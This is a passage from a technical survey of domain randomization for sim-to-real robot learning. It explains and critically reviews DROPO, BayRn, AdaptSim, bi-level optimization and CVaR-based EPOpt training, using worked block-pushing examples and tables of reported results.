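log E_{ξ ∼ p_φ(ξ)} [ Π_t p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, ξ) ].

In an appendix, Fickinger and colleagues describe the average for each transition as an approximation. It loses information about how long a parameter keeps its value.

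Suppose the patches are only 1 cm wide and a sensor records the block's speed many times during each slide. The measured frictions are still 0.4 and 0.6, so the fit is again about 0.50 ± 0.10. But each real slide now crosses dozens of patches, so a push of 2 N·s always moves the block about 0.41 m. In the training simulators, where friction stays constant during a slide, the same push usually moves it between 0.34 and 0.51 m. With frictions limited to within two standard deviations of the mean, the best push in training is 2.14 N·s. This push stops the real block at 0.47 m instead of 0.50 m, because the policy was trained for variation that real slides don't have.

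### How DROPO computes the fit

DROPO, which Tiboni and colleagues developed for simulators that provide neither likelihoods nor derivatives, works as follows:

1. Record a data set on the real system, either with an existing safe policy or by guiding the robot by hand. Synchronize the sensors and resample the recordings at the simulator's time steps.
2. Choose an initial mean and standard deviation for each parameter, and draw K settings from the resulting distribution.
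3. For each setting and each recorded state s_t, put the simulator in that state, run the next λ recorded actions, and note the state it reaches.
4. Fit a Gaussian to the K states reached from the same starting point. Call its mean s̄ and its covariance Σ, and add a fixed noise variance ε to each diagonal entry of Σ.
5. Calculate the log-likelihood of the real state s_{t+λ} under this Gaussian, and add up the results over the data set.
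6. Adjust the means and standard deviations to raise the total, and repeat from step 2 until the search converges.
7. Train a policy, drawing a new ξ from the fitted distribution for each episode.

Step 6 uses CMA-ES, as DROID does. Running several actions in step 3 makes the motion larger relative to the sensor noise. Resetting the simulator to each recorded state prevents errors from accumulating over a rollout but requires measurements of the full state.

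If a person guides the robot, the recording contains no commands, so they have to be inferred from the motion. Tiboni and colleagues do this by assuming that the robot's controllers follow commands perfectly. This is never quite true, but they report that DROPO worked despite the error.

Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood in step 5 is

−½ [ log det Σ + (s_{t+λ} − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s_{t+λ} − s̄) ].

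The first term penalizes wide predictions, and the second penalizes real states that are far from the prediction relative to its width. On the floor with large patches, each distance is 8.5 cm from the average, so a prediction with a standard deviation of 8.5 cm makes each one about 1,200 times as likely as a prediction with a standard deviation of 2 cm does. The squared-error score in DROID does not reward spread in this way, so it favours a single value.

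DROPO treats the parameters as independent, so it cannot represent correlations such as heavier blocks tending to have less friction. It also truncates each distribution at two standard deviations and redraws impossible values, such as negative masses.

### Choosing the noise term

The noise variance ε determines how much of the scatter DROPO attributes to the parameters. On the patchy floor, setting ε to the true measurement variance of 0.0004 m² gives a friction spread of about 0.10. If ε is 0.0076 m² or more, DROPO attributes all the scatter to measurement error, and the fitted spread falls to zero. If ε is 0, DROPO also attributes sensor noise to varying friction.

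Tiboni and colleagues suggest raising ε until the squared error between the real states and the average simulated states stops falling meaningfully. In their simulated tests with known noise, this error dropped sharply when ε reached the true noise variance, and DROPO also recovered the spread of the parameters best at that value. Smaller values made the estimated spread too wide, and larger ones shrank it toward zero.

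More varied experiments could also separate the two sources of scatter. Doubling the push on the block quadruples the scatter due to friction but leaves the sensor noise the same. If every push in the log has the same strength, the engineer has to measure the sensor noise separately or rely on the tuning rule.

### Tests on a simulated hopper

In these tests, the methods estimated the masses of the hopper's four body parts from two logged rollouts with 1,000 transitions in total, or eight seconds of motion. When the masses were fixed, DROPO and DROID recovered them to within a gram. With observation noise of variance 0.00001, DROPO's estimates were still within 4 g. BayesSim was much less accurate. Without noise, for example, it estimated the thigh at 5.34 kg instead of 3.93 kg.

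In a further test by Tiboni and colleagues, ten transitions were enough when the measurement noise had a variance of about 10⁻⁸ or below, while noisier recordings needed several hundred.

They then varied the three leg masses during the recording, drawing new values every 25 transitions with a standard deviation of 0.25 kg. DROPO recovered both the means and the spreads. DROID's distributions were far too narrow, and BayesSim's kept some spread but had less accurate means. DROPO's result is expected, because it averages over ξ for each transition. DROPO does not learn how often the masses change, because the fitted distribution does not include that information.

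In another test, the simulator contained an error that none of the methods could correct. The torso was 1 kg too light, and only the other three masses could change. The real masses were constant. The methods arrived at these values, in kilograms:

| | Thigh | Leg | Foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mass | 3.93 | 2.71 | 5.09 |
| DROPO | 4.71 ± 0.67 | 3.18 ± 0.21 | 4.39 ± 0.83 |
| DROID | 4.02 | 3.59 | 4.85 |
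| BayesSim | 3.49 ± 1.58 | 2.90 ± 1.47 | 4.60 ± 1.54 |

DROID's standard deviations were below 0.00001 kg. DROPO widened its distribution because no single setting could reproduce every transition, so its spread reflects the simulator's error, not variation in the masses.

Tiboni and colleagues trained policies on each distribution, with the simulated torso still too light, and tested them on the correct hopper. Over three repetitions, the DROPO policies performed best and came close to a policy trained directly on the correct hopper. DROID and BayesSim did much worse. BayesSim's wide distribution produced cautious policies that moved forward more slowly. Policies trained on randomly chosen uniform ranges varied in performance, and some transferred well.

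Accurate mass estimates did not predict good transfer. Over the three masses combined, BayesSim's means were closest to the true values and DROPO's were furthest away. The experiment supports DROPO as a whole but does not show how much the spread contributed, because DROPO and DROID differ in both their means and their spreads, and no policies were trained on DROPO's means alone.

### Pushing a box in simulation

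Another simulated test had a robot arm push a box whose mass, friction and centre of mass changed after each rollout. The log contained 50 short rollouts, or 30 seconds of motion. Tiboni and colleagues report these distributions, with DROID's negligible spreads left out here:

| Parameter | True distribution | DROPO | DROID | BayesSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass (kg) | 0.70 ± 0.30 | 0.79 ± 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.70 ± 0.27 |
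| Sideways friction | 0.80 ± 0.20 | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.89 ± 0.22 |
| Forward friction | 0.80 ± 0.20 | 0.68 ± 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.84 ± 0.26 |
| Sideways centre of mass (cm) | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.4 | −1.1 ± 30.9 |
| Forward centre of mass (cm) | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 0.9 ± 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 ± 23.4 |

DROPO recovered the spread of forward friction well but greatly underestimated the spread of mass and of sideways friction. The recorded pushes went mainly forward, so sideways friction had little effect on the data. BayesSim was closer on mass and friction, but its spread for the centre of mass extended far beyond the box.

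The task was to push the box to a target in front of the robot and to its left. DROPO's policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true distribution. DROID's did noticeably worse, even worse than policies trained with uniform randomization. A fitted spread should help most in conditions like these, where the real parameters did vary and the robot could correct its motion as it pushed.

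### Results on real robots

In the first hardware test, a Kuka arm hit a hockey puck toward a target on a whiteboard. The log consisted of five random hits lasting 37.5 seconds, although the puck moved for only about a second in each. The simulator had 18 uncertain parameters. Policies trained on either DROPO's or DROID's distributions left the puck significantly closer to the target than policies trained with uniform randomization, and the two methods did not differ significantly.

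Tiboni and colleagues attribute the tie to the task, since the robot cannot correct a shot after the hit. The block results support this explanation. On the floor with large patches, a policy trained at friction 0.48 pushes with 2.17 N·s and gets an average return of −0.0100. Training on the fitted distribution barely changes this, with a push of 2.14 N·s and a return of −0.0097. A simpler reason for the tie is that DROPO's fitted spread for the puck's mass was only 0.2% of the mean, and its spreads for friction were about as small, so both methods were also in effect training on single values.

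In the second hardware test, a Franka Panda arm pushed a box with steel bolts on one side and bubble wrap on the other. A person guided the arm once, for about 13 seconds, to produce the entire log. Each method then produced policies from three repetitions, and the robot ran each policy five times. DROPO's policies consistently left the box closer to the target than the others did, and in the best case left it 2 cm away. DROID, BayesSim and uniform randomization performed about equally on average.

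Tiboni and colleagues conclude that good transfer needs both accurate identification and randomization. Their simulated tests partly support this, but their test on the real box does not. DROPO's standard deviations in that test were again tiny, at 0.00013 kg for a mass of 1.07 kg and 0.003 or less for friction. The means from DROPO and DROID differed much more. DROPO put the centre of mass 1.2 cm to one side of the middle, and DROID put it 2.8 cm to the other. DROPO's advantage on hardware therefore probably came from better means rather than from randomization. Its likelihood weights the errors in position, speed and angle by their predicted variances, which may have helped.

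The comparisons also required changes to the other methods. DROID originally matched joint torques, but here it matched recorded states, a sensible change for objects that the arm pushes or hits. BayesSim normally runs the same policy in simulation and reality, but here it had to replay fixed actions. With the real box, one version of BayesSim placed the centre of mass more than 20 cm from the middle, outside the box. The results show that BayesSim worked poorly with a log of this kind, but they are weaker evidence of how it performs when the original policy is available.

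### Consistency, and a spread that shrinks to zero

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the right answer as the data grow. Fickinger and colleagues prove this for the distribution that maximizes the formula at the start of this section. They assume that the real system matches the simulator at one setting, ξ*, and that the recorded transitions are independent. They also make these assumptions:

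- The simulator's probability density for the next state is bounded and changes continuously with ξ.
- The search covers a bounded range of means and covariances.
- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution. An appendix relaxes this to allow rare exceptions.
- Only a distribution with all its probability on ξ* reproduces the real transition probabilities. This is the identifiability assumption.

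As the log grows, the average log-likelihood approaches a constant minus the KL divergence between the real next-state distribution and the one that p_φ predicts, averaged over the recorded states and actions. This divergence is zero only if the two distributions match, which, by the identifiability assumption, happens only when p_φ has mean ξ* and zero covariance.

The first theorem establishes weak consistency, which means that as the log grows, the probability that the fitted mean and covariance miss their limits by more than any fixed tolerance falls to zero. The second establishes strong consistency, so the fit converges with probability one as a single log keeps growing. This theorem also requires a bound on how fast the log-likelihood changes with φ. The bound holds if the transition probabilities depend smoothly on ξ, and Fickinger and colleagues argue that simulators with hard contacts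 usually meet this condition. Contact can make the motion change abruptly with the robot's position, but a small change in mass or friction still has a small effect on the transition probabilities.

With enough data and a correct simulator, offline domain randomization becomes ordinary system identification. This is the right outcome if the real system has one fixed setting, because the best policy for ξ* is the best policy for the real system. The theorems do not cover the patchy floor, which has no single true friction. They also do not apply directly to DROPO, which replaces the exact average with a Gaussian approximation and may not find the best φ. Most physics simulators are deterministic and have no bounded density until someone adds noise, as DROPO does with ε.

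In practice, the spread may shrink while the mean is still wrong. To prevent this, Fickinger and colleagues propose E-DROPO, which adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

max over φ of log-likelihood(φ) + β H(p_φ), where H(p_φ) = ½ log[(2πe)^d det(covariance)].

Here d is the number of parameters and β sets the size of the bonus. In a simulated lifting task with four unknown masses, the error in the means with 20 rollouts fell from 6.19 kg to 1.44 kg, and with 40 rollouts it fell from 3.35 kg to 2.28 kg.

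This is weak evidence for the bonus. The true value of every mass was the midpoint of its search range, so a method that ignored the data and returned the midpoints would have had no error. Nearly all of the error came from one mass of 167 kg, and E-DROPO became less accurate with more data. The experiment compared only the estimated masses and did not test any trained policies.

### When the log covers too little

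If the log doesn't contain enough information to identify ξ*, several values of φ can explain the data equally well. Fickinger and colleagues call these values the identified set. They prove, without assuming identifiability, that the fit approaches this set as the data grow, although it may not converge to any single value in it.

For a log of pushes, the set contains every combination of mass and friction with the correct product m²μ. The fitted distribution could put all its probability on a 1 kg block with friction 0.4, or on a 0.8 kg block with friction 0.625. A Bayesian posterior would spread over all the combinations that the prior allows. The maximum-likelihood fit can instead concentrate tightly around one of them, and a policy for dragging the block would then train on a mass that may be wrong.

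The logged data cannot determine the distribution of a parameter that has no effect on the recorded motion. If the block never moves in the log, every mean and spread for its friction fits equally well. The fitted distribution then depends on where the search started and how it proceeded, so a wide distribution is not evidence that the friction really varies.

Fickinger and colleagues also prove that a small change in the mix of recorded states and actions cannot add explanations far from those already in the set. But it can remove some. Adding even a small share of steady pulls to the log of pushes would leave only the correct mass and friction, as long as the search range excludes the very high friction that also fits. With few pulls, though, the estimate could stay imprecise for a long time.

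### From consistency to returns

Consistency doesn't tell an engineer how much data to collect. An appendix comes closest, with a bound on how far the average log-likelihood from n transitions can be from its limit. The probability that this error reaches 3r for any φ in the search region is at most

2 (4Dℓ/r)^k exp(−n r² / 2B²),

where D is the width of the search region, ℓ limits how fast the log-likelihood changes with φ, k is the number of values in φ, and B bounds the size of the log-likelihood. The probability falls exponentially with n.

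Turning this into an error bound for the parameters would also require knowing how much the likelihood drops as φ moves away from its true value. The proof shows that the drop is positive but gives no formula for it. If two parameters have nearly identical effects, the drop could be extremely small, and the log would then need to be extremely long. The bound also assumes that transitions are independent, but successive transitions in a rollout are usually dependent.

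Fickinger and colleagues build on the worst-case analysis by Chen and colleagues to bound the loss in return relative to the optimal policy. If some policy loses at most C in each of N simulators, a policy trained with uniform randomization over them can lose up to NC in the correct simulator. If the fitted distribution instead gives the correct simulator a probability of at least α, the same argument limits the loss to C/α, which improves the bound on the sim-to-real gap by a factor of up to N.

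The improvement applies only once the log is large enough for the fit to give the correct simulator that probability, and the theorem doesn't establish how large that is. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy for the fitted distribution, which a learning algorithm may not find. A separate bound in the appendix, for simulators that cannot match reality, allows for imperfect training but treats ξ as if it were redrawn at every step. An engineer can't use any of these results to predict the return of a policy trained on a log of a particular size.

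## Choosing the distribution by the return it yields on the real system

Trajectory matching, Bayesian inference and maximum likelihood all fit a parameter distribution to recorded motion. Engineers want the distribution that trains the best policy, which may not be the one that fits best, because an error in the simulator lowers the real return only if it changes what the policy does.

In the earlier example, the simulator fixes the block's mass at 1 kg when the real block weighs 0.9 kg, and training at a false friction of 0.405 gave exactly the right push. Training at the true friction of 0.5 gives a push of 2.21 N·s, which sends the real block 0.62 m instead of 0.50 m, for a return of −0.0138. The false friction trains a better policy because it cancels the error in the mass.

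### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied programs that train a neural network to predict the next state, then use its predictions to plan actions with a high reward. The network is trained only to give recorded transitions a high likelihood, regardless of which predictions matter for the reward.

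They compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of a pole on a cart and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Models with a higher likelihood on recordings of expert behaviour tended to yield more reward. On data from the whole range of states and actions, they found no clear trend.

They also searched for a model that predicts well but controls badly. Starting from a cart-pole model with a reward of 176, they used CMA-ES to change its last layer, which holds about 1% of its weights. The objective was to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood fell. The reward dropped to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly.

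This proves that a model can predict well and still lead to poor control, but ordinary training may rarely produce such a model. A neural network also has far more parameters than a physics simulator with a few masses and frictions, so it has more room for errors of this kind. Both tasks were simulated.

As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Performance fell when all the training data lay too close to that path, because the model couldn't handle small deviations from it. A model for control therefore has to be accurate both at the states the task visits and at nearby ones.

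### The two-level problem

The alternative is to choose φ by the real return itself:

max over φ of R_real(π_φ), where π_φ = argmax over π of E_{ξ ∼ p_φ(ξ)} [ R_ξ(π) ].

Here R_ξ(π) is the policy's expected return in simulator ξ, and R_real(π) is its expected return on the real system. Training the policy is the inner level, and the search over φ is the outer level.

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) described an early form of this search in an extended abstract, *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*. Their outer level used the cross-entropy method, which samples candidates, keeps the best and samples again near them. They trained policies in one simulator, DART, and used another, MuJoCo, in place of the real system. The optimized distributions raised the return by an average of 102% for a hopper and 80% for a two-legged walker, and the smallest gain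 over five runs of each was 19%. However, the starting distribution was crude, with a variance of 1 for every parameter from link damping to gravity, and a sensible hand-set distribution would have left less room for improvement.

### Bayesian Domain Randomization

Real runs are expensive, so the outer level has to learn as much as possible from each candidate. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, introduced a method for this called Bayesian Domain Randomization (BayRn). In their experiments it worked as follows:

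1. Draw five settings of φ at random from an allowed range, and train a policy on each distribution.
2. Run each policy five times on the real system and record its average return.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the pairs of φ and average return.
4. Use the Gaussian process to choose the next φ.
5. Train a policy on the new distribution, run it five times, add the result and fit the Gaussian process again.
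6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the average return passes a success threshold, or until 15 more candidates have had their turn. Then train a final policy at the φ with the best predicted return.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. After fitting, it gives a predicted return and an uncertainty for every φ, including untested values. The uncertainty is small near tested values and grows with distance from them.

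Step 4 maximizes the expected improvement,

EI(φ) = E[ max(0, R_real(π_φ) − R_best) ],

where R_best is the best result so far and the average is over what the Gaussian process considers possible. Suppose one candidate will almost certainly beat the best result by 0.002. Another has a predicted return equal to the best result, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their expected improvements are 0.002 and 0.004, so the method tries the second.

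For the 0.9 kg block, let each candidate distribution put all its weight on one friction value. Three random candidates might give these results:

| Friction in training | Push | Real stopping point | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.71 N·s | 0.37 m | −0.0168 |
| 0.5 | 2.21 N·s | 0.62 m | −0.0138 |
| 0.6 | 2.42 N·s | 0.74 m | −0.0580 |

A smooth curve through these returns peaks between 0.3 and 0.5, which is also the widest gap between tested values. The next candidate would therefore lie near 0.4, and its policy would stop the block at 0.49 m. The search finds a nearly perfect push but does not show that the simulated mass is wrong.

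### BayRn on two robots

Muratore, Eilers and colleagues first tested BayRn on a simulated Furuta pendulum whose two pole masses were hidden. Using only returns, it estimated the masses to within 1% and 4% of their true values. The simulator could reproduce the target system here, so the parameters that gave the highest return were also nearly the most accurate.

On the real Furuta pendulum, BayRn adjusted eight numbers, the means and variances of four masses and lengths. In its second task, a robot arm had to swing a ball on a 30 cm string into a cup about twice as wide as the ball. For this task, BayRn adjusted ten numbers that described the string, the ball and the arm's joints. The arm followed a fixed motion without feedback, and a person entered a return of 1 for a catch, 0.5 if the ball hit the rim and 0 otherwise.

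One search needs up to 100 real rollouts, five for each of up to 20 candidates. To compare the finished policies, Muratore, Eilers and colleagues trained 20 policies with each method and ran each five times, for 700 rollouts in total over both tasks.

On the pendulum, policies trained at the data-sheet values failed completely. The median policy from each of BayRn, SimOpt and uniform randomization solved the task, but results varied much more with uniform randomization. SimOpt usually succeeded, but its update sometimes moved to extreme parameters. The next policy was then useless, and its poor rollouts made the following update worse. BayRn keeps all its earlier results, so one bad candidate does less damage. On the ball task, BayRn outperformed uniform randomization. SimOpt could not be used there because the arm recorded no motion for it to match.

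These results show that a single number per rollout can be enough to choose a useful distribution. They are weaker evidence of how much the search improves on a good fixed distribution. According to the paper, each experiment started from means and variances drawn at random from the allowed ranges, and uniform randomization kept those values throughout. On the pendulum, its means could be up to 20% away from the data-sheet values. BayRn's final means were within 5% of the data-sheet values, so a fixed distribution centred on the data sheet might have done nearly as well.

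### AdaptSim

In BayRn, the outer search starts from nothing on each new system. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptSim*, moved most of that search into simulation. Their method trains a neural network, the adaptation rule, to propose changes to the distribution:

1. Choose a simulator with hidden parameters to stand in for the real system, and choose a random starting distribution.
2. Train a task policy on the distribution and run it in the hidden simulator.
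3. Give the rule the distribution's mean and the recorded motion. For each parameter, the rule raises the mean by a fixed step, lowers it or leaves it alone. A step is 10 to 15% of the parameter's range.
4. Train a task policy on the new distribution, and reward the rule according to that policy's return in the hidden simulator.
5. Continue for several updates, then start again with another hidden simulator.

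The rule is not rewarded for recovering the hidden parameters, so it need not recover those that don't affect the task. The spread of the distribution stays fixed.

On the real system, the trained rule makes the same kind of update, using only the motion recorded in a few rollouts. The method usually starts from two distributions, updates them separately, and keeps the policy with the highest real return.

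Ren and colleagues compared AdaptSim with BayesSim and with a single fitted value on three tasks: swinging up a simplified double pendulum, pushing a bottle so that it slid to a target, and scooping up food with a spatula. A robot arm performed the last two. The table gives normalized returns in sim-to-sim tests, where higher is better. Some targets had all their parameters inside the range the methods searched. Others had at least one parameter outside it, and the rows for those targets are averages over four targets.

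| Task | True parameters | AdaptSim | BayesSim | Single fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | Inside the range | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Double pendulum | Outside | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Bottle pushing | Inside | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Bottle pushing | Outside | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Food scooping | Inside | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Food scooping | Outside | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

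When the simulator could reproduce the target, fitting a single value did almost as well as AdaptSim. For targets outside the simulator's range, AdaptSim had a large advantage only on the pendulum, and much of that came from one target whose damping was five times the upper limit. On one bottle target, AdaptSim did slightly worse than both alternatives.

The pendulum task provides the clearest evidence that more accurate simulator parameters can yield a lower return. For all four targets outside the range, BayesSim found parameters whose motion was closer to the target's, with discrepancies of 11 to 56, compared with 18 to 76 for AdaptSim. Yet its policies earned lower returns than AdaptSim's. The researchers could compute the best policy exactly for any parameter setting of this task, so poor policy training cannot explain the difference.

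On the real robot, AdaptSim's lead was generally larger. It was the only method to scoop up thin slices of imitation cucumber, succeeding in three of five trials. It chose an ellipsoid to represent the slices, although they are cylinders. BayesSim chose a cylinder, and its policy failed every time. AdaptSim failed on Brussels sprouts, which Ren and colleagues consider too different from anything in the simulator. The update rule is trained only on simulators inside the range, so its updates are not guaranteed to suit a system outside it.

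AdaptSim requires fewer real runs but more computation. For scooping, training the rule took 36 hours, whereas BayesSim's whole procedure took about 6. After that training, ten rounds of adaptation took only 30 minutes, and AdaptSim used the same rule for all the foods.

### Differentiating the trained policy

BayRn and AdaptSim test changes to the distribution without first calculating how those changes will affect the policy. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) derives that effect and uses it to find which direction to change each simulator parameter. The method adjusts single values of ξ rather than a distribution.

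Let w be the policy's weights and h(w, ξ) the gradient of the simulated return with respect to w. At the end of training, the policy is at a local optimum, so h(w, ξ) = 0. If ξ changes slightly, h is no longer zero at the old weights, and the weights have to move to make it zero again. The implicit function theorem gives the size of this move:

dw/dξ = −(∂h/∂w)⁻¹ ∂h/∂ξ.

The chain rule then gives the effect on the real return:

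dR_real/dξ = (dw/dξ)ᵀ ∇_w R_real.

Everything in the first formula comes from simulated rollouts. The last factor in the second formula, the gradient of the real return with respect to the weights, comes from real rollouts and measured rewards.

For the block, the only weight is the push J. At a simulated friction of 0.5, the trained push is 2.21 N·s, with ∂h/∂J = −0.41 and ∂h/∂μ = 0.90, so the push grows by 0.90/0.41 ≈ 2.2 N·s per unit of simulated friction. The 2.21 N·s push is too hard for the real 0.9 kg block, and each extra N·s lowers the real return by 0.13. The real return therefore falls by 2.2 × 0.13 ≈ 0.29 per unit of simulated friction, so the method lowers the simulated friction. Small steps bring it to 0.405.

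A neural network has thousands of weights, so the matrix ∂h/∂w is too large to invert directly. Anand and colleagues solve one system of linear equations without forming the full matrix. They also prove that, under smoothness and stability conditions, ξ can be changed before the policy finishes training, as long as the policy learns faster than ξ changes. This could remove the need for a full training run per candidate, which is the largest part of BayRn's computation.

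The experiments are small and entirely simulated. The target return improved and settled from five random starting points in a problem with three states and two actions, and in a one-dimensional system with noise. The third task was to hold a quadrotor in place in two dimensions. The simulator started with half the true mass, and the first policy hovered in the wrong place. The method adjusted the mass, the arm length and the weights in the simulated reward, and nearly closed the gap, although the final mass still differed from the true value. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the target also reduced the gap, so the experiment does not show that adjusting the simulator is better.

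The method finds only a local optimum, and its derivation assumes that the simulator's transition probabilities change smoothly with ξ. In large networks, the matrix ∂h/∂w can also be nearly singular, so that a small error in the data produces a very large update.

### When choosing by return is worth the cost

A ruler is enough to measure the real reward for the block, and a person watching is enough for the ball, but simulated rewards often include contact forces or exact positions that no sensor on the robot records. A return also reduces a rollout to a single number, so a failed catch scores 0 whether the string was too long or the joints were too stiff. A recorded trajectory could help distinguish the two causes.

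Each distribution tried also requires training a policy. For the pendulum, BayRn's settings imply at least 3.6 million simulated steps per policy, or ten hours of simulated motion, and a search can involve 20 such policies before the final one. The Gaussian process cannot distinguish a bad distribution from a training run that failed for unrelated reasons. The engineer can guard against this by repeating any run that ends with a low simulated return. Noise in the real rollouts also inflates the best measured return. If 20 candidates were equally good, the highest of their measured averages would still exceed the true value by nearly two standard errors, so the chosen policy needs new test runs to estimate its return.

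If real rewards are available, the robot could also learn from them directly. Ren and colleagues tested this on a task in which the robot pushes a heavy bottle. AdaptSim reached a normalized return of about 0.83 with 16 real trials. Learning directly on the robot took 40 trials to reach 0.84, and a BayRn-style search had reached only 0.79 after 40 trials. The policy in this task chose only an angle and a speed. In the scooping task, where the actions were more complex, direct learning achieved little, and a simulator was much more useful.

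The distribution may also suit only one task. A friction of 0.405 is ideal for pushing the 0.9 kg block in the faulty simulator. If the new task were to tilt the floor until the block starts to slide, a policy trained at 0.405 would tilt it by just over 22°, but the real block does not slide until nearly 27°. Vuong and colleagues leave open whether a distribution found for one task helps with others, and Ren and colleagues did not study several tasks at once.

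These drawbacks can be worth accepting when the simulator is misspecified, because no parameter setting will make it accurate. A fitting method then has to reduce some errors in the simulated motion at the expense of others, without knowing which ones affect the task. Choosing by real return accounts for this automatically, because the return depends on how well the policy performs the task. With an accurate simulator this advantage mostly disappears, and fitting makes better use of each rollout. AdaptSim's results follow this pattern, though its lead outside the parameter range was sometimes slight.

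The two aims can also be combined. Several parameter settings often give the same real return, and Anand and colleagues suggest choosing the one that best predicts the recorded data. If the engineer had made the block's mass adjustable, adding a tilt test would favour a setting with the right friction and mass, without changing the best push.

The four kinds of update compare as follows:

| Update | Real data needed | Real reward needed | Output | Main risk |
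|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory matching (SimOpt) | A few rollouts per round, with recorded motion | No | A distribution whose width does not measure uncertainty | The discrepancy gives weight to errors that don't affect the task |
| Bayesian inference (BayesSim) | Rollouts of a policy that also runs in the simulator | No | A posterior over fixed parameter values | False certainty if the simulator or the prior range is wrong |
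| Maximum likelihood (DROPO) | A log of states and actions from before training | No | A distribution that can represent real variation | The log lacks motions that the task requires |
| Real return (BayRn) | Several rollouts per candidate, with only their returns | Yes | A distribution that trains a good policy for the task | High cost in real runs and training, and a result that suits one task only |

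## Training the policy on hard or adversarially chosen simulators

Each of these updates produces a distribution p_φ(ξ), but the engineer still needs an objective for training the policy on it. The methods described so far mostly maximize the average return, so a policy can fail badly in a few simulators if its return in the others is high enough. If such failures would be serious, an engineer may prefer to concentrate training on the harder simulators, or to train a second program to find them.

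### Average return, CVaR and the worst case

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases. It lies between the average and the worst case:

- average return: max over π of E[R]
- CVaR: max over π of E[R | R ≤ Q_α]
- worst case: max over π of min over ξ of E[R | ξ]

Here R is the return of one rollout in a simulator drawn from p_φ, and Q_α is the value that a fraction α of rollout returns fall at or below. With α = 1, CVaR is the average return over all rollouts.

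Suppose the 1 kg block slides on a dry floor with friction 0.5 in 90% of runs and on a wet floor with friction 0.3 in the other 10%. The target is still 0.50 m.

| Objective | Best push | Return when dry | Return when wet | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.11 N·s | −0.0022 | −0.0649 | −0.0085 |
| CVaR, worst half | 2.02 N·s | −0.0067 | −0.0387 | −0.0099 |
| Worst case | 1.92 N·s | −0.0156 | −0.0156 | −0.0156 |

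Of every 100 runs, the worst 50 include all 10 on wet floors and 40 on dry floors. Training on the worst half therefore doubles the share of wet-floor runs from 10% to 20%.

The worst-case push would be 1.92 N·s even if the floor were wet only once in a thousand runs. Worst-case training depends only on which values are possible under p_φ, not on how probable they are, so real data can change the policy only by ruling a value out completely. A Gaussian gives every value nonzero density, so the engineer has to set hard limits by hand.

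*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu et al., 2022) describes a compromise called distributionally robust training, which trains the policy for the worst distribution of simulators in a chosen set. This usually gives less cautious policies than training for the worst single simulator. CVaR is one version, with a set that depends on α.

### How EPOpt trains on the worst rollouts

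EPOpt's distribution update is Bayesian, but its policy training uses CVaR. Rajeswaran and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Draw 240 parameter settings from p_φ.
2. Run the current policy once in each simulator.
3. Rank the 240 returns and find Q_α.
4. Discard every rollout with a return above Q_α.
5. Update the policy once with the remaining rollouts, using a standard policy-gradient method.

With α = 0.1, only about 24 of the 240 rollouts affect each update. Small values of α therefore waste most of the rollouts and make the updates noisier.

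Starting with only the worst rollouts made learning unstable. A policy-gradient method makes actions from good rollouts more likely and those from bad ones less likely. An untrained hopper needs examples of good hopping, but step 4 discards its best attempts. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the rollouts for the first 100 iterations and switched to the chosen α for the last 100.

The method also needs a good baseline, an estimate of the return the policy would collect from a given point in the rollout. The update then depends on whether a rollout did better or worse than this estimate. Without a baseline, performance fell quickly once training switched to α = 0.1.

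EPOpt's algorithm differs slightly from its stated objective, because it ranks individual rollouts by their return instead of ranking simulators by their expected return. A rollout can end up in the worst tenth because its simulator is hard, or because an unlucky start made the hopper fall in an easy one. The algorithm therefore trains the policy to handle bad luck as well as difficult simulator parameters.

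### Results on the simulated hopper

Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, then tested the trained policies on a grid of settings. These are the returns for some of their values of α:

| Training | Mean | Standard deviation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, at the mean parameters | 1,710 | 1,140 | 414 | 1,323 |
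| All rollouts (α = 1) | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst half (α = 0.5) | 3,122 | 1,009 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst fifth (α = 0.2) | 3,097 | 665 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Worst tenth (α = 0.1) | 3,063 | 579 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst twentieth (α = 0.05) | 2,889 | 502 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Randomization accounts for all of the gain in mean return, since every α below 1 lowers the mean. Training on the worst tenth of rollouts (α = 0.1) lowers the mean by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile of return. Reducing α further to 0.05 lowers both, perhaps because this leaves only about 12 rollouts for each update. Training on the worst half did not improve the 10th percentile, so the benefit depends on choosing α well.

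The test grid also favours cautious training because it weights extreme settings as heavily as central ones, although extreme settings are rarer under the training distribution.

In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 in every training simulator, while friction, damping and inertia still varied, and then changed the mass at test time. The policy trained with α = 0.1 still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training had also varied the mass. Learning to cope with some errors can evidently help with others left out of ξ. But the test covered only one omitted parameter in an otherwise correct simulator, and a real robot may differ from the simulator in ways unlike changes in friction and damping.

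### CVaR as an adversary with a budget

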